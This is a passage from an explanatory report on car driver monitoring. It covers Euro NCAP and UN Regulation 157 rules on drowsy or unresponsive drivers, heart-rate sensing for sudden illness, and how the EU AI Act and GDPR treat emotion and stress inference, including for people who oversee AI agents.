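Euro NCAP, the organisation that gives new cars in Europe their safety ratings, asks for more than the law does. To get its highest ratings, a car must track the driver's eyes and head continuously and adjust its driver assistance to the driver's state, according to Euro NCAP. The criteria for 2026 are in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026):

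| Driver's state | Sign of it | Response beyond a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy | Sleepiness above 7 on the nine-point scale, or an equivalent measure | More sensitive collision warnings or braking, and more sensitive lane support |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | The same, or automatic speed control and lane centring |
| Asleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds | The same as for a microsleep |
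| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for at least 6 seconds, or no look at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | The car slows to a stop or to below 10 km/h |

More sensitive braking means the car warns or brakes at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver, which is about 5.6 metres at 100 km/h. A false alarm therefore does little harm, so this response is near the mild end of the earlier ranking.

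A car that turns on speed control and lane centring for a sleeping driver is making a handback without consent, and Euro NCAP gives carmakers credit for this. It is much easier to justify than a handback triggered by heart rate. A driver whose eyes have been closed for three seconds at 130 km/h has travelled 108 metres without seeing the road, so the automation will almost certainly steer better.

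The emergency stop must begin within five seconds of the start of the urgent warning. If that warning begins once the driver's eyes have been closed for six seconds, the car begins the stop no later than 11 seconds after the eyes closed. Any response from the driver cancels the stop.

Euro NCAP also expects the cameras to work for all skin tones, for drivers aged 16 to 80, and in light from near darkness to bright sun. If very dark sunglasses stop the system from working, it has to tell the driver within ten seconds. Cameras that measure heart rate would need similar tests.

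### When the car is already driving itself

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems that drive at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds that they could take over. The regulation's examples of such signs are blinking, eye closure, conscious head or body movements and use of the driver's controls.

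Suppose the driver collapses and shows no more of these signs. If the car reacts as late as the regulation allows and then starts to stop as soon as it may, this happens:

| Seconds after the collapse | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 | The car classifies the driver as unavailable and gives a distinctive warning |
| 45 | It issues a takeover request |
| 49 | The request becomes more insistent, for example with vibration |
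| 55 | The car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| 64 | It comes to a standstill from 130 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² |

A minute is much longer than Euro NCAP's 11 seconds, but the automation keeps driving throughout, whereas in a manually driven car nobody would be steering.

The regulation doesn't mention heart signals, but its list of signs that a driver is available is open, so a carmaker could propose heart rate and try to justify it with evidence. That would be an odd choice, because a pulse doesn't show that someone is awake. The regulation also lets the car classify the driver as unavailable at any time, which might include when they seem too stressed. The car would then have to warn the driver, ask them to take over if the warning went on for 15 seconds, and stop if they didn't. A stress trigger would therefore end the automated drive instead of extending it.

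Other parts of the regulation rule out some of the actions that people have proposed for heart-rate triggers:

- The driver has to switch the system on deliberately and be available to take over. A car could recommend automated driving to a stressed driver, as Hyundai Mobis's controller would, but it couldn't start the system by itself. If the car had classified the driver as too stressed to take over, even the driver couldn't start it.
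- When something unexpected happens, such as the lane markings disappearing, the car must issue the takeover request as soon as it detects the problem. It can't wait for the driver's pulse to settle. Before a motorway exit it has more freedom, as long as it could still stop in time if the driver didn't respond.
- After the driver takes over, the car may reduce its steering support gradually, but it may not switch automatically to a system that keeps steering or controlling speed. This limits Melnicuk and colleagues' idea of leaving some assistance on for drivers with a high workload.

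*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the same UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. If a car never needs a person to take over, there is little reason for it to include sensors that measure whether its occupant could.

### Sudden illness

Some sudden illnesses should be much easier to detect with a heart sensor than stress is. In a cardiac arrest, for example, the heart stops pumping blood effectively, and a car wouldn't need data on the driver's usual pulse to detect that. The right response is also clearer, because an unconscious driver can't drive and the automated system only has to do better than a car with no one in control.

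Other illnesses are harder to detect from heart rate. A common faint usually slows the heart, an epileptic seizure usually speeds it up, and a stroke may leave the pulse in its normal range. A lost signal is also ambiguous, because electrodes in a steering wheel stop recording a heartbeat both when the driver's heart stops and when the driver lets go of the wheel.

The other difficulty is that collapses are very rare. Suppose that one happens in every million hours of driving, and that a heart sensor catches all of them but gives a false alarm every 10,000 hours. Someone who drove for an hour a day would get a false alarm about once in 27 years, which sounds excellent. But there would still be 100 false alarms for every real collapse, and each could stop a car in fast traffic. If the car also required the driver's eyes to have been closed for two seconds, and only one false alarm in 1,000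 coincided with that, about 91 per cent of alarms would be real. (All these numbers are invented.)

In that example, the heart sensor lets the car recognise an unresponsive driver after two seconds instead of six. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 110 metres in those four seconds. The sensor could help even more when a driver loses consciousness with their eyes open and facing the road.

None of the experiments described so far involved a driver falling ill, so they don't show how well a car would detect illness. Researchers can't give volunteers heart attacks, and an actor slumped over the wheel has a healthy heartbeat. Safety ratings don't show this either. The European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* describes the new tests as rewarding systems that can detect a medical emergency, but Euro NCAP's protocol mentions sudden sickness only as a likely reason for a driver to become unresponsive.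 A carmaker earns the same two points, out of 30 for driver engagement, whether its system detects the illness or only that the driver's eyes are closed. The protocol allows "other means" of recognising an unresponsive driver sooner, which could include a heart sensor.

### Gaze and driving compared with heart rate

Gaze and steering are more direct measures than heart rate of whether someone can drive safely. People can't respond to a hazard they haven't seen, and weaving is itself bad driving, whereas a fast pulse only suggests that someone might drive badly.

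Gaze also gives a faster signal than heart rate. A camera can detect within a few seconds that a driver has looked away, whereas drivers' heart rates took an average of 16 seconds to respond to a takeover request in the Ljubljana experiment. Steering is slower to show drowsiness, because the car has to record it for a while before a change in the pattern is clear. This delay matters less, since drowsiness usually builds up over many minutes.

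It is less clear which signal is more accurate. The EU's pass mark for drowsiness sets no limit on false alarms, so it can't be compared with the earlier estimates for heart sensors. Du and colleagues' model of takeovers gives a fairer comparison, because it used both kinds of signal from the same drivers. Adding gaze raised the model's accuracy more than adding heart and skin signals afterwards did, but the heart and skin signals raised its F1 score more. In that paper, the F1 score gives more weight than accuracy does to the rare bad takeovers.

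The best argument for measuring the body is that gaze can't show whether a driver understands what they are looking at. UN Regulation No. 157 counts a driver as attentive if they are mainly looking at the road ahead. A panicking driver who stares at the lorry in front would pass a camera check based on this rule, and so might a driver whom an alarm has just woken from deep sleep.

Heart rate is a poor way to fill this gap, because the driver staring at the lorry and one who has noticed it, checked the mirrors and started to brake may both have a fast pulse. Measuring whether the driver's gaze has narrowed would be more informative, for example by detecting that they have stopped checking the mirrors before changing lanes. Before a planned takeover, the car could also ask the driver to do something that requires understanding the road, such as confirming which lane is closed.

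### The ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its annual global turnover, according to Pingen (2025). The Act cites such systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as concerns, and heart-based stress detectors have the same weaknesses.

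Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, which in this Act includes heartbeats and ECG recordings. The guidelines interpret emotions broadly, with examples including anger, excitement and embarrassment. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count, so an employer may use AI to detect that a professional driver is tired and suggest a break. A trigger that only compares the pulse with a threshold set by an engineer may not count as AI, but a trained detector would.

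Stress is in neither list, but the guidelines seem to treat it as an emotion. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, reports that the guidelines exclude general monitoring of well-being, such as detecting stress or burnout, from the medical and safety exception. Stress monitoring would need an exception only if the ban applied to it. A company could reply that its system measures a physical state, as a fatigue detector does. That is plausible if the system reports only a fast pulse, but much less so if it reports that the person can't cope. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the line between emotion and fatigue is thin.

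The guidelines count vehicles as workplaces and include self-employed people, so a stress detector in a lorry cab would need the safety exception. That exception covers the protection of life and health, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. Preventing crashes clearly fits that purpose. Necessity is harder to show, because cameras and steering data already provide much of the relevant information and most stress alarms would probably be false. The company also couldn't reuse the data, so a dispatcher who used stress scores to decide whom to promote would be breaking the law. The ban doesn't apply to someone driving their own car on a private trip, though a stress detector there could still count as a high-risk system, and the driver would have to be told about it.

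An employer would find it much harder to justify monitoring an office worker who oversees AI agents. If the agents edit customer records, a mistake puts money or privacy at risk, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the safety exception doesn't cover protecting property. The employer has a better case if the agents control a chemical plant. Detecting boredom could also be illegal, since the European Commission mentions monitoring employees' boredom as a use of emotion recognition. An employer might therefore be allowed to time an overseer's breaks by strain or boredom in a scientific experiment, which the Act exempts, but not in ordinary office work.

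Employers could legally monitor fatigue instead, or count how many harmless fake mistakes an overseer catches, which doesn't require inferring emotions. The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for personal training if managers responsible for staff don't see the results and the system doesn't affect the person's job. An overseer could perhaps use a heart monitor this way to learn how they react to pressure.

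### Heart data and privacy

Heart recordings that a company can link to a driver are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They get stronger protection if they reveal something about the driver's health, as an ECG may by showing an irregular heartbeat. The company would then need a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, which employees can rarely give freely to an employer. It is less clear that this applies to a pulse reading that the car uses for a few seconds and then deletes.

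The GDPR also gives stronger protection to biometric data, but only when a company uses them to identify someone. The AI Act's definition has no such condition, so heartbeat data can count as biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered a bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data but still considered the practice a serious risk to people's rights.

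Personal baselines raise a privacy problem, because the car has to identify the driver and keep data from earlier journeys. The EU's drowsiness rules require the warning system to work without biometric information, and the distraction rules forbid that system from identifying the driver. A carmaker that recognised drivers by the shape of their ECG would have to keep that feature separate from the compulsory warnings. It would be simpler for the driver to log in, and the car could store the baseline instead of sending it to the company.

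### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 adds duties for the organisations that use these systems. In discussing software that assesses the risk of crime, the European Commission explains that overseers need competence, training and authority. They should understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and avoid trusting it too readily. They should step in to prevent harm and stop the system if it isn't working properly.

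These duties concern an overseer's skills and powers, and they don't require an employer to measure anyone's pulse or stress. They are, however, a reason to pause AI agents when the overseer's heart speeds up, rather than let them act without approval.

An amendment to the EU AI Act, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI that is part of a car's safety equipment, the Act leaves most requirements to vehicle-approval law. The ban on inferring emotions at work already applies.

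A stress monitor that qualified for the safety exception would count as high-risk, so from December 2027 an employer who used one on its overseers would also need someone to oversee the monitor. The law might not require an overseer for the agents, because software that only corrects customers' addresses would not normally be high-risk.
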